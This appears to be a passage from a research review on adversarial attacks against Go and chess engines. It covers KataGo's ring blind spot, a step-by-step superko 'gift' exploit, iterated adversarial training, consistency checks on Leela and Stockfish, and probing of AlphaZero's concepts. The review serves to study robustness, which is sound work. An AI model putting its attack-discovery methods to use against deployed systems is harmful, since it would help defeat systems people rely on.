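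The win rates in the table depend partly on how good each adversary happened to be, so their rise doesn't mean that retraining made KataGo worse. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the 27% won by the adversary trained specifically for that network. The researchers guess that the December 2023 adversary had settled by chance on a narrow method that was hard to improve. It made almost the same shape inside the ring in every game. They also suspect that retraining had left fewer rings that KataGo misjudged, which would force an adversary to be more precise.

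The newest adversary builds a larger, oblong ring. This ring also beats the December 2023 network, so the weakness was probably there before Wu added the February positions, and those positions did not remove it. This is what one would expect if the network had learned to handle only particular rings, since a general rule learned from them should have covered this one too.

Attacks became harder in some ways. Each later adversary took more computation to train in total than the original, and none matched the original's win rate at 4,096 visits. But an attacker who already has an adversary doesn't have to repeat all of that training. The last 293 V100-days of adversary training used about 0.7% as much computation as had gone into the May 2024 network.

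Human players also found the retrained network harder to beat. *Positional adversarial training* describes how Pelrine copied the new methods against the December 2023 network. With the narrow method, he failed more than 20 times before beating it at 512 visits. In that game he timed his last threat so that it also captured a valuable part of KataGo's group, which made it look like an ordinary move. He found the method with the larger ring much easier, and beat KataGo at 4,096 visits after two failures.

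### The gift exploit

The researchers also trained another adversary, starting from an early version of the original one that had not yet learned to capture rings. They hoped this would encourage it to explore. The new adversary found a different mistake and beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games when that network used 512 visits. The researchers consider the network superhuman at 64 visits. Training the adversary, including the earlier training it started from, took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

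The exploit depends on a rule called positional superko, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier arrangement of the board. It works as follows:

1. KataGo has one stone next to an adversary group that should be dead, and adds a second stone there for no good reason.
2. The adversary captures both stones.
3. KataGo would normally take back the capturing stone. That would leave the board exactly as it was before the gift, so the rule forbids it.
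4. The adversary uses the extra turn to complete a second eye, and its dead group comes to life.

In one game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and repeated the offer several times. At move 344, the same offer let a large group live. Soon afterwards, a second group came back to life on the other side of the board, and KataGo lost by 10.5 points.

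KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its input marks any move they forbid. But the recapture becomes illegal only after the adversary has taken the stones, so the mark appears too late to stop the network from giving them away. Wu examined the network's raw outputs and found that changing the superko rule did not change its predictions in these positions. He points out that the same shape is common in ordinary games, where the order of moves usually makes it harmless, and that the choice of superko rule affects almost no positions. His best guess is that the network overgeneralizes from the harmless cases.

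As with rings, a judgement that is nearly always right fails in a rare exception. This flaw is much smaller, however. Wu describes it as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, so a modest amount of search often corrects it. Pelrine could exploit it only when KataGo played without search, and his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

Retraining also seems to have worked better here. After Wu added positions from these games, the adversary lost all 200 of its games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. The evidence is still weaker than for rings, because the researchers did not train a new gift adversary against that network. The original ring adversary had also stopped winning after retraining, so the original gift adversary's losses alone don't show that the flaw was repaired.

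### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's retraining used a small number of ring positions because Wu also wanted to keep the program strong in ordinary games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes a more intensive attempt. Starting from the June 2022 network and the original adversary, researchers trained a victim to resist the latest adversary, then trained an adversary to beat the new victim, and repeated this for nine rounds.

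In each defence, the victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary's play could vary, so nobody had to choose the positions by hand. In each attack, the adversary then trained against a frozen copy of the improved victim.

With 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training to resist. But the victims rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries play Go badly. They also depended on search, since each new victim was still exploitable when it played with one visit. So the networks had learned enough for search to find the right move, but they could not reliably judge rings without it.

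Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 5,114 V100-days of compute, about 18 times the 282 used for defence. A network can therefore learn to resist any one attack method with relatively little compute once someone has found it, but finding enough methods to train against is difficult.

The final victim could beat all the earlier adversaries. But the last adversary, which no victim had trained against, won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training this adversary took 26% as much computation as training the victim, counting KataGo's original training and all the earlier rounds.

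The victim lost to the last adversary because it had not learned enough from the earlier ones, rather than because it had forgotten them. Throughout the nine rounds, its training data included games from every earlier round, and it kept its defences against the old methods. In the discussion where Wu set out his theory of double counting, another commenter imagined a different failure, in which a network learns to avoid rings in one corner, then forgets this while it learns about the next corner, and so on forever.

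The researchers also wanted to know whether the victim could resist an adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds. They trained two:

- The first started from the early version of the original adversary and won 81% of games at 512 visits. Its training used less than 5% as much computation as the victim's.
- The second started from the finished original adversary and won 91% at 512 visits, after 211 V100-days of further training.

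Both new adversaries won far less often when the victim searched more. At 4,096 visits, they won only 4% and 5% of games, and training them further brought little improvement. The June 2022 network had been far easier to beat at that level of search. The nine rounds therefore gave the victim some protection, at least against adversaries that had not been trained alongside it.

The researchers warn against treating this as a lasting defence. The last adversary in the nine rounds had trained against opponents using no more than 512 visits, yet it still won often against opponents using 65,536. The original adversary had also improved suddenly after a long stall, so a flat training curve does not rule out another jump.

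The retraining that protected the final victim also made it weaker at normal Go. When both networks used 4,096 visits, the June 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final victim, a lead of roughly 115 Elo points, even though the final victim had received all the earlier network's training and more.

### One concept or a very large family of cases

All nine adversaries captured rings, but they arranged the stones differently. The first made a small living group inside the ring and led the victim to give the ring an eye. The second built a very large inner group. The fourth to sixth claimed an area, then let the victim enter it and cut off part of it. The seventh and eighth added ko fights. The ninth also tried ko fights but abandoned them for a small diamond of stones.

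The researchers say these differences hardly matter to a person, since anyone who knows how to beat one version would almost certainly know how to beat them all. They conclude that what the network learns about one variant does not transfer smoothly to the next. They base this on game results and stone patterns, and did not examine the victims' activations to see how the networks represent each variant.

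Wu agrees that too little transfers, but the variety of ring fights he describes implies that the variants differ more than they seem to. For instance, an eye of four or more points behaves differently in a capturing race from a smaller one, and a ring may have another ring inside it. In his interview with Go Magic, he described the possible combinations as an explosion, because three or four groups can be involved at once and each extra factor multiplies the number of cases. Even professionals who have studied capturing races all their lives find many of them difficult.

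The disagreement is partly about whether the retrained networks fail in hard positions or easy ones. The published examples are easy. In the main ring attacks, KataGo could have saved itself by capturing the group inside the ring, which had few liberties and no way to escape. The first of the two new adversaries against the final victim is just as simple to refute, although its position looks complicated. It leads the victim to build a ring held together by bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones with a one-space gap between them. A joint is normally safe because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner connects on the other. The adversary surrounds the ring and threatens to split a joint. The victim connects, using up a liberty it needs, and loses the whole ring on the next move. It could have captured any of several loose stones instead.

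The researchers estimate that an amateur would find the right defence virtually 100% of the time. Their definition makes this slightly easier than it sounds because it lets an all-knowing observer choose when the person takes over from the program, so the person doesn't have to notice the danger unaided in the middle of a long game. Still, amateurs who played the original adversary beat it without such help.

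So variety can't fully account for the failures. A player with a sound concept of a ring's safety might still misread a complicated ko, but would not lose to such simple threats. Variety does explain why adding examples has not fully repaired the flaw, because each adversary needs only one gap and training has little effect on gaps that nobody has found.

KataGo does seem to have learned at least something general, rather than storing each ring separately. It took several hundred million training steps to learn to resist the original adversary, but it learned faster when Wu added positions from the later one. Some of its earlier learning may have carried over, although the later adversary also used a narrower method that was probably easier to learn. Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to misjudge. He gave no figures, but the low win rates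 of old adversaries support his claim.

The results are consistent with a network that generalizes from each ring to similar ones but not to all rings, so it seems to need examples from across the whole range. KataGo's skill in ordinary capturing races may also depend on practice with many related cases, if Wu is right that self-play teaches it those races better because they are common.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

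No published test appears to show whether KataGo's 2025 and 2026 networks still have this flaw. The May 2024 network in the table was the last and strongest of its size. KataGo had already begun releasing larger networks, but the researchers did not test them because that would have required adapting their software.

KataGo's developers continued to work on such weaknesses, and KataGo's *Extra Networks* mentions training on blind spots and misjudged positions "ongoingly through 2025". It also warns that Go networks in general are weak with very large groups or capturing races, and that very shallow networks are weaker still. In the interview Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu considered the underlying problem unsolved. He said that adding positions by hand mostly worked, but that nobody knew how to make a network judge rings reliably.

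The networks changed considerably after that interview. In April 2026 KataGo began using a large new convolutional network for self-play, and that network was still its strongest in July. KataGo's developers said in September that training problems were probably holding the transformers back, but according to them a transformer was the strongest network by mid-November.

The switch to transformers gives little reason to assume that the flaw is gone, since the experimental vision transformer also lost to ring attacks. But that network had not trained on hand-written ring positions, so its losses don't show how KataGo's new transformers would do. Shin Jin-seo won a match against KataGo in July 2026, but he played normal Go with a handicap, so his win doesn't show whether the flaw remains.

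KataGo rates each new network by its results against other KataGo networks. These results can't settle whether retraining repaired the flaw, because none of the opponents plays to build rings. A more informative test would be to continue training an existing adversary against one of the new transformers. The earlier networks show that the flaw could remain even if the adversary lost every game at first.

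## Equivalent positions that engines judge differently

One way to look for an engine's mistakes is to show it two positions that must have the same value and compare its evaluations. If the evaluations differ by D, at least one of them is wrong by D/2 or more, even if nobody knows the true value. This takes less computation than the method Wang and colleagues used to expose KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups, which required training a program for the equivalent of six years on one graphics processor.

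In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied this method to the full Leela engine, including its tree search. They normally used 400 visits per position, which is enough for superhuman play.

### Four kinds of pairs

The researchers compared Leela's evaluations before and after four changes:

- Turning or reflecting the board. Only pawns and castling (a special move of the king and a rook) give a chessboard a direction. Without them, a position is worth the same in any orientation.
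- Swapping the two sides, so that White gets Black's position, Black gets White's, and the turn changes hands too.
- Playing a forced move. If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the value.
- Playing the move Leela recommends. The evaluation is meant to predict the result of best play, so it should hardly change when the player makes the best move.

For the last three checks, the researchers used 400,000 middle-game positions from master games. Positions without pawns are rare in such games, so for the first check they randomly generated 200,000 of them, giving each side the same four pieces. For each generated position, they recorded the largest difference in evaluation across seven rotated or reflected versions.

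Leela's evaluations run from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). A difference of 0.5 means a difference of 25 percentage points in the chance of winning, if the chance of a draw stays the same.

| Check | Differ by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned or reflected board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
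| Swapped sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Leela is consistent most of the time, but differences above 0.5 occurred in about 180 of the positions without pawns and 120 of the master-game positions with a recommended move. In the worst published example, turning or mirroring the position changed Leela's estimate of the chance of winning by 69 percentage points.

Nearly all of Leela's training positions have pawns, so training did little to teach it that rotating a board without pawns leaves the position equivalent. This may explain its inconsistent evaluations of rotated boards. Leela Zero similarly uses separate mechanisms for Go ladders that run in different directions. Leela's good result when the sides are swapped may be weak evidence of what it has learned, because it scores every position from the point of view of the player to move. If its input is also oriented that way, the network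 receives almost identical inputs for the two boards.

In one of the master-game positions, Leela recommends that Black move a rook to e8 and gives Black a 68% chance of winning. Once the rook is on e8, Leela gives Black 0%, because the move lets White go for checkmate. Leela scores a position by the move it ranks highest, so the 68% is its estimate for the rook move, and that estimate is clearly wrong. Black may still have had a better move that would have justified 68% for the original position.

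The check can't catch the opposite mistake, in which an engine overlooks a good move. In one puzzle that Sandmann and colleagues analysed, Leela's network estimates an 82.3% chance of losing, but a 100% chance of winning after a queen sacrifice. If an engine in such a position recommends a losing move instead, its evaluation is low both before and after the move, so the engine passes the check.

### The effect of more search

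Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different amounts of search. With one visit, 11.2% of evaluations changed by more than 0.25. This fell to 0.5% with 100 visits, 0.2% with 400 and 0.03% with 3,200.

The one-visit figure probably overstates how poorly the network evaluates positions. Sandmann and colleagues found that the network's estimate before a move reflects all the moves the network might play, including bad ones, so the estimate should rise after a good move.

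More search removes fewer of the large differences in evaluation when the board is turned. Going from 400 to 1,600 visits reduced the share of recommended moves with a difference above 0.25 from 0.2% to 0.06%. For turned boards, tested on random positions without pawns, the share fell only from 0.6% to 0.4%. This may be because every position the search can reach from such a board also has no pawns, so the network is evaluating unfamiliar positions throughout the search.

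Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare errors, so the researchers also searched for them with a genetic algorithm. They started with 1,000 random boards and selected those whose evaluations changed most when the board was rotated 180 degrees. They combined and altered these for up to 20 generations, then started again, until they had tested 50,000 boards. With 1,600 visits, the two evaluations differed by more than 0.5 for between 0.2% and 0.5% of the boards in three such runs, compared with 0.05% of random boards. A small random sample can therefore make an engine look more reliable than it is, although these rates don't show how often Leela errs in real games.

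### Mismatches that come from the search

A mismatch proves that an evaluation is wrong, but it doesn't prove that the engine has a faulty concept. The clearest evidence for this comes from Stockfish. Fluri and colleagues found that Stockfish also failed all four checks, both with its neural network and with its older, handwritten evaluation. When both versions examined 81,000 positions per evaluation, turning the board changed the result by more than 0.25 in 12.4% of cases for the handwritten version and 3.6% for the neural one. (These figures aren't comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish declares a win or loss certain much more readily.)

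Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, looked for the cause. Metamorphic testing means checking a program on related inputs. In a position from a Magnus Carlsen game, Stockfish put White ahead by 0.66 pawns when it searched to a depth of 20, or ten turns for each player. With the sides swapped, it put Black ahead by 2.17 pawns, but at depths of 19 and 21 the two evaluations agreed within the researchers' tolerance.

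The researchers traced most such differences to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. Reflecting the board changes that order, which affects how the search proceeds and the value it has reached when it stops. When they modified Stockfish to consider corresponding moves in the same order, most of the differences disappeared. For every position in a sample of 200 realistic ones, they found a search depth beyond which the mismatches stopped. They describe the effect as a feature of the search, not a bug.

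Leela searches differently, so this explanation may not apply to it. Running its network alone on turned boards would remove the search from the comparison, but Fluri and colleagues give one-visit results only for recommended moves. It is therefore unclear how much of the mismatch comes from the network's evaluations and how much from the search.

A mismatch also doesn't show that the engine would lose a game. It may choose the same good move on both boards even if it is wrong about the odds. Conversely, an engine can pass a consistency check by making the same mistake on both boards. KataGo, for example, would probably misjudge a large ring in any orientation. Wang and colleagues also used a consistency check when they built pairs of closed and broken rings, and it exposed the error because they already suspected that the ring mattered.

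### Adding stones that should not matter

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, tested Go programs by adding one or two "meaningless" stones to positions from real games. A stone counted as meaningless if placing it changed the chance of winning by at most 10 percentage points compared with passing. In the Go tests, the stone also had to be inside an area one player already controlled.

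This test needs a judge because no rule of Go guarantees that a particular stone is irrelevant. The researchers used KataGo with 800 visits as the judge and gave it the best move from the original position as a hint. They looked for positions where the extra stones caused the tested program to misjudge the chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points, or to play a move that reduced its chance of winning by at least that much.

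In one position, Black can kill a large white group by playing at E1, and KataGo with 50 visits does so. The researchers added one stone of each colour, at B19 and P1. KataGo then made a mistake that even an amateur can see by playing at E11, which saved four black stones but let the much larger white group escape.

The researchers tested KataGo with different amounts of search on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. With one visit, they could induce both a wrong estimate and a losing move in every game by adding at most two stones. With 50 visits, they could induce a wrong estimate in 58% of the games and a losing move in 68%. When they could add only one stone, those figures fell to 53% and 21%.

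These percentages count games with at least one successful example, and the average game had about 600,000 possible altered positions, so they don't mean that KataGo errs in most positions with an extra stone. Wang and colleagues also estimate that KataGo needs more than 50 visits to be superhuman.

Three amateur players reviewed 100 of the examples and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They recognized all the moves that the stones induced as mistakes when the network had played without search, but only 70% when it had used search, because those mistakes were subtler.

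Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network takes the recent moves as input along with the stones on the board, and the two extra stones appear as the latest moves. This history implies that KataGo has just played a pointless stone. An attacker who could force it to do that would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

This is a strong objection to using the method to beat KataGo, but a weaker one to using it to test concepts. Apart from the rules against repeating a position, the value of a Go position depends only on the stones and whose turn it is. A program with a sound concept of which groups are in danger should find E1 whatever the last two moves were.

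Lan and colleagues' results suggest that the move history causes many of these errors. When they told KataGo that White's latest move was at E3, even the network alone chose E1. Averaging the network's move probabilities over two histories that ended with different moves cut the success rate of one-stone attacks on its choice of move from 84% to 58%, and of two-stone attacks from 100% to 89%. In ordinary games, the most urgent point is often near the opponent's last move, so the network may have learned to favor moves there. That shortcut would be a different flaw from its misjudgment of rings.

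### Chess positions unlike the training games

More recent studies have tested chess networks on positions that rarely or never occur in their training data. None used an engine as strong as Leela with search, but they help distinguish a network's knowledge of the rules from its judgment.

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish's moves. They first removed every position with pieces a player can get only by promoting a pawn, such as a third queen or a second bishop on squares of the same colour. The network is an average player, with a Lichess rating of about 1550.

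In positions of the kind that had been removed, the network still chose a legal move about 97% of the time. Its move matched Stockfish's first choice in about 30% of these positions, compared with 56% of ordinary positions. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% of its moves were legal but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice.

The low agreement exaggerates the loss of judgment, because a player with a huge advantage often has many winning moves and Stockfish's top choice is only one of them. On puzzles with a single good move, which are a fairer test, the network matched Stockfish 67.7% of the time in unfamiliar kinds of position and 70.5% in familiar ones. So some of its judgment carried over to combinations of pieces it had never seen.

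A harder test of whether a model has learned the rules is to search for sequences of legal moves that lead it to reply with an illegal one. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) did this with models that generate chess games move by move. The errors of models trained on random games mostly involved the king. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested six general-purpose language models, including GPT-5.1, on 500 pairs of original and turned positions. No model evaluated the two positions within three pawns of each other in more than 10.6% of the pairs, and the models often declared the turned position illegal. Because these models are not chess engines, their failures provide little evidence about Leela.

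*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* examines concepts directly, using probes trained to detect six of them, such as control of the centre, in a chess transformer of grandmaster strength. The researchers tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting order of the pieces behind the pawns. With the most accurate type of probe, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts (strong, secure squares for a knight) and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre.

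The researchers conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns. The evidence for this is weak, because a probe's failure doesn't show that the network lacks the concept. The drops in their results are only 1 to 12 percentage points, although they give 10–20% in their summary. They also didn't test whether the network uses these concepts to choose its moves.

Self-play can leave such weaknesses in place because the search avoids the positions that would reveal them. *Search-contempt* (2025) gives a chess example in which a network without search evaluates a losing position (−0.82) as level (0.004). An ordinary search doesn't reach the position, so it never enters the training games and the network never learns from its mistake. The paper proposes a modified search that seeks out positions the network misjudges, so that the next round of training is more likely to correct the errors.

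## Does superhuman play show sound concepts?

People who study chess or Go with an engine usually trust it because it wins. They reason that it wins across an enormous range of positions, which no table of memorized cases could do, so it must have sound concepts of the game.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an early 2023 post about KataGo's defeats, describes similar reasoning. Its author saw Go as a simple game with few basic concepts, and so had been "utterly certain" that the leading programs had learned liberties, live groups and dead groups robustly.

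### The argument from strength

KataGo trained on 57 million games, or roughly 14 billion positions if a game lasts 250 moves. Nearly all of these positions come from games in which both players judge positions the same way and try to win by ordinary means, so they cover a narrow range. The ring attacks produce positions outside that range, and KataGo lost almost all of those games. A winning record shows how well a program handles the positions its opponents bring about, but provides almost no information about the rest.

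The second step is correct, but it rules out only memorization. Go has about 10^170 legal positions, and no network could store more than a tiny fraction of them. A network could still rely on an approximate rule instead of a sound concept. For example, a rule might count liberties correctly for every group without a loop but fail on every large ring. That rule would give the right answer in countless new positions, so success in new positions can't distinguish it from a correct one.

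The conclusion fails because a flaw can have almost no effect on results in ordinary play. Suppose two copies of an engine differ only in how they judge rings, and one game in a thousand depends on that judgment. If the copy with the sound concept won all of those games, it would score 50.05% against the other, a lead of about a third of an Elo point. Researchers would need about four million games to distinguish that lead from luck. If both copies had the flaw, their games would not reveal it at all.

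Superhuman play supports the weaker conclusion that the network guiding the search must judge most common positions well, especially those that often decide games. But that strength comes from the network and the search together, and the search may correct some of the network's mistakes.

### Four tests of a concept

Evidence from inside a network can go further than a rating, but it comes in several kinds that are easy to confuse. A sound concept should pass four separate tests:

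- **Reading:** a probe can read the concept from the network's activations.
- **Intervention:** changing the stored concept changes the network's play accordingly.
- **Rare positions:** the concept stays correct in positions that training seldom or never included.
- **Conflict:** the concept decides the output when other tendencies favor a different move.

A hypothetical Go network shows why the reading and intervention tests are not enough. Suppose it stores a number L for the liberties of one of its groups and scores the move that defends the group as 12 − 2L. The best move elsewhere normally scores 5, and the network plays whichever move scores higher.

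| Position | True liberties | Stored L | Score for defending | Score elsewhere | Network's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group, safe | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 | Elsewhere |
| Same group, L overwritten | 6 | 1 | 10 | 5 | Defends |
| Ordinary group, in danger | 1 | 1 | 10 | 5 | Defends |
| Large ring, in danger | 1 | 9 | −6 | 5 | Elsewhere |
| Ordinary group, in danger, with a distraction | 1 | 1 | 10 | 13 | Elsewhere |

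A probe trained on ordinary groups would read L perfectly, and overwriting L changes the network's move as it should. But the network loses the ring because L is wrong there, and better counting would save it. Better counting would not save the last group, where L is already right. The network loses that group because its tendency to answer the opponent's latest move adds 8 points to a move on the other side of the board.

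Both failures occur in real networks. In rare positions, KataGo misjudges whether a group is safe. Leela's look-ahead passes the reading and intervention tests, but in thousands of puzzles other influences on the output override it.

The conflict test is fair only where the concept determines the best move. A good player often abandons a group in danger because it is worth little, so a network that does the same has not failed the test. Puzzles with a single winning move avoid this problem. The test on rare positions can never be completed, because a concept that holds in every position tried so far may fail in a new kind of position.

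Even the reading test can overstate what a network recognizes if it checks only how often a signal is right when active, and not how many cases it misses. Lin and colleagues compared some of the internal features they found in a large Leela network with explicit rules they wrote for them. A feature for enemy knights matched its rule perfectly. A feature for squares where the enemy queen threatens checkmate fit its rule 67% of the time it was active, but it was active in only 10% of the cases the rule covers. The researchers attribute such gaps to networks splitting one human concept among several narrower features. If so, finding one of these features does not show that the network recognizes every such threat.

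### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero offers some of the best evidence for sound concepts, because it learned chess without seeing a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched its network for concepts that people use. They used ordinary code to calculate each concept's value in positions from 100,000 human games. Some concepts, such as king safety, came from Stockfish 8's evaluation function. The researchers programmed another 116, such as whether a player has a pinned pawn.

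For each concept, the researchers trained simple linear probes on every layer of the network at many stages of its training, then tested them on positions not used to train the probes. Many concepts were hard to read from the raw input or an untrained network, but became much easier to read from the network after about 32,000 of its million training steps. Near the middle of the trained network's 20 layers, a probe could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall evaluation.

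The researchers also checked how well piece counts alone predict AlphaZero's own evaluation, using the formula

v ≈ tanh(w · d + b)

Here v is the value head's output, d lists how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens one side has, and w contains a weight for each type of piece. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, and b is a constant. In three training runs that started from different random parameters, the fitted weights, measured in pawns, approached the pieces' conventional values.

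Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero before he saw the other results. He thought the version from training step 16,000, which lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000, valued pieces only crudely. He thought king safety was the main difference between later versions. The concepts began to predict AlphaZero's evaluation in roughly the same order, which makes it more plausible that they affect play, but this is still a correlation.

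The probes can't show that AlphaZero uses these concepts. In a longer preprint of the same study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept. They also say that intervening is difficult because chess concepts overlap. Changing a position to remove the chance to capture a queen, for example, may also change whether a king is in check. Changing the network's activations directly avoids this problem, but it may put the network into a state that no real position would produce.

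The study also doesn't test rare positions. The probes were trained and scored on human games, where a concept and the features that usually accompany it nearly always appear together. KataGo's count of liberties might score very well on such a test, because ordinary games contain few large rings of stones.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* tried to fill this gap with shuffled starting positions, where its probes were less accurate. Probes trained only on the shuffled positions did little better, reaching 72.5% for knight outposts compared with 72.4% for probes trained on ordinary chess. If the network stored the same concept in a different form on shuffled boards, new probes should have found it. But the researchers had only 40 shuffled positions for each concept, which may be too few to train a good probe.

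### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Looking for human concepts in AlphaZero won't reveal anything it may have learned about chess that people don't know. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for such knowledge and tried to teach it to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

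They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In each position, AlphaZero's tree search produces a preferred line and several worse ones. The researchers looked for a direction v in the network's activations that satisfies

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

where z⁺(t) stands for the activations after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻(t) for those after t moves of a worse one. A direction that satisfies this condition is consistently stronger along the line AlphaZero chose. Among all such directions, the researchers took the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero.

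Many of these directions are useless or describe familiar ideas, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. They first checked whether an earlier AlphaZero network, which chose the right move in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, could learn the concept from examples. This step removed 97.6% of the directions. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from AlphaZero's games did not describe them consistently better than activations from human games.

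Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts, all without being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and did worse on 2.

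The study is very small. Each grandmaster had different concepts, so the result for a concept usually rests on one person and four puzzles before and after. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because the published results imply an error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain would still be more than twice its standard error, but the evidence would be much weaker than the reported error suggests.

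The experiment with grandmasters also had no comparison group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. The participants may have learned AlphaZero's general style, or just to look for stranger moves, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. The experiment with networks did include this comparison, and the student networks learned more from a concept's own examples than from random ones. So the directions probably do correspond to something that a concept's example positions share.

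The grandmasters' answers don't show whether AlphaZero's concepts are sound, because an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. A consistent mistake could also pass the filters for teachability and novelty. For example, KataGo wrongly rates large rings as safe. Another network could learn this mistake from KataGo's judgements, and human players don't share it.

In the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) strengthened concept directions inside the network, and it solved puzzles better. This adds evidence that the directions affect play, but the researchers did not test rare positions or conflicts.

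### Do learners converge on the same concepts?

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, some concepts fit the world so well that any capable learner will arrive at them. Liberties seem like an ideal example because they follow directly from the rule for capturing stones. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* therefore treats KataGo's failure as evidence against the hypothesis.

A commenter under the post makes the argument more precise by saying that if a concept is natural, learning should pull nearby alternatives towards it. KataGo instead seems to have settled on a slightly different concept that agrees with the real one almost everywhere. If the flawed version is as easy to find as the real one, it is hard to see what makes the real one natural.

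Wu replied that there are two simple concepts here. The first is the set of all empty points next to a group. The second is the running total passed from stone to stone, which fails on rings. The first is more elegant mathematically, but the second is easier to compute because it keeps no record of which stones it has already counted. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code that follows connections through a graph but forget to mark the places it has visited, so the code fails when the connections form a loop.

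Others think KataGo's concept is a good approximation that fails in edge cases. One commenter wrote that KataGo had almost learned the natural concept and that methods for making networks more robust would probably bring it closer. The post itself left open whether KataGo had one or two faults that some extra training could remove, or a vast number, with a new exploit after every repair. The later attacks on retrained networks favor the second possibility for rings, but they do not show that KataGo's other concepts are equally unreliable.

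*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment* takes a third view, that a network learns particular arrangements that tend to win rather than the principle behind them. On this view, a network's concepts are only as general as the games it learned them from. This fits the rarity of rings in self-play, but it fits less well with the transformer that Mészáros and colleagues trained, which kept most of its puzzle-solving ability on combinations of pieces absent from its training.

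The fourth view is that a network is a collection of heuristics with some algorithms among them. Sandmann and colleagues come close to this view when they ask whether this kind of training can produce a network that reliably prefers a calculated solution to a habit. In 63.4% of the puzzles whose solution Leela finds and then rejects, the solution is still the top move after the last attention heads have acted. The only remaining step, a small network that processes each square separately, then changes the top move. The network therefore contains both the calculation and the habit, and neither generally overrides the other.

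These views are more compatible than they seem. AlphaZero's training runs agreed on what the pieces are worth, which affects almost every game. They disagreed on how Black should meet the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening, where the choice hardly affects results. Two of four runs gave the Berlin defence about 90% probability, while the other two gave it less than 8% and strongly preferred a different move. Human experts consider the two replies about equally good.

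The same principle would explain the errors on rings, since a liberty count that fails only on loops hardly affects results in training. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and an experimental transformer also misjudge rings, which suggests that different networks tend to arrive at similar concepts, but their shared concept differs from the one people use. These cases are therefore evidence against the hypothesis that capable learners arrive at the correct concept, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they arrive at the same one.

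### Human blind spots

People have blind spots too, and no one concludes from their mistakes that they lack concepts. The world champions in the AlphaZero study missed 39 of their first 52 puzzles, and after studying the solutions they still missed more than half of the new ones. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players overvalue material and find it harder to switch between the two sides of the board.

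Commenters on the post about KataGo discussed whether a computer could find a similar weakness in Magnus Carlsen, long the world's top-rated chess player. An attacker with a perfect simulation of Carlsen could play millions of games against it to look for weaknesses. Nobody can do this to a real person, who would also notice the pattern and adapt, so people may look more robust partly because nobody has attacked them this way. The post's author agreed that such a search would find flaws in Carlsen's play, but expected that only another elite player could exploit them. KataGo's flaw is more troubling because strong amateurs have exploited it, and so has a program that loses to novices.

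Rings also show a difference in how people and networks learn. Wu's estimate of how rare rings are implies that someone who has studied 10,000 games has seen fewer than ten that mattered, far fewer than KataGo could have met in training. Yet amateurs seem to judge rings better than KataGo does. The evidence for this is games against the adversary and the researchers' own estimate, not a controlled experiment.

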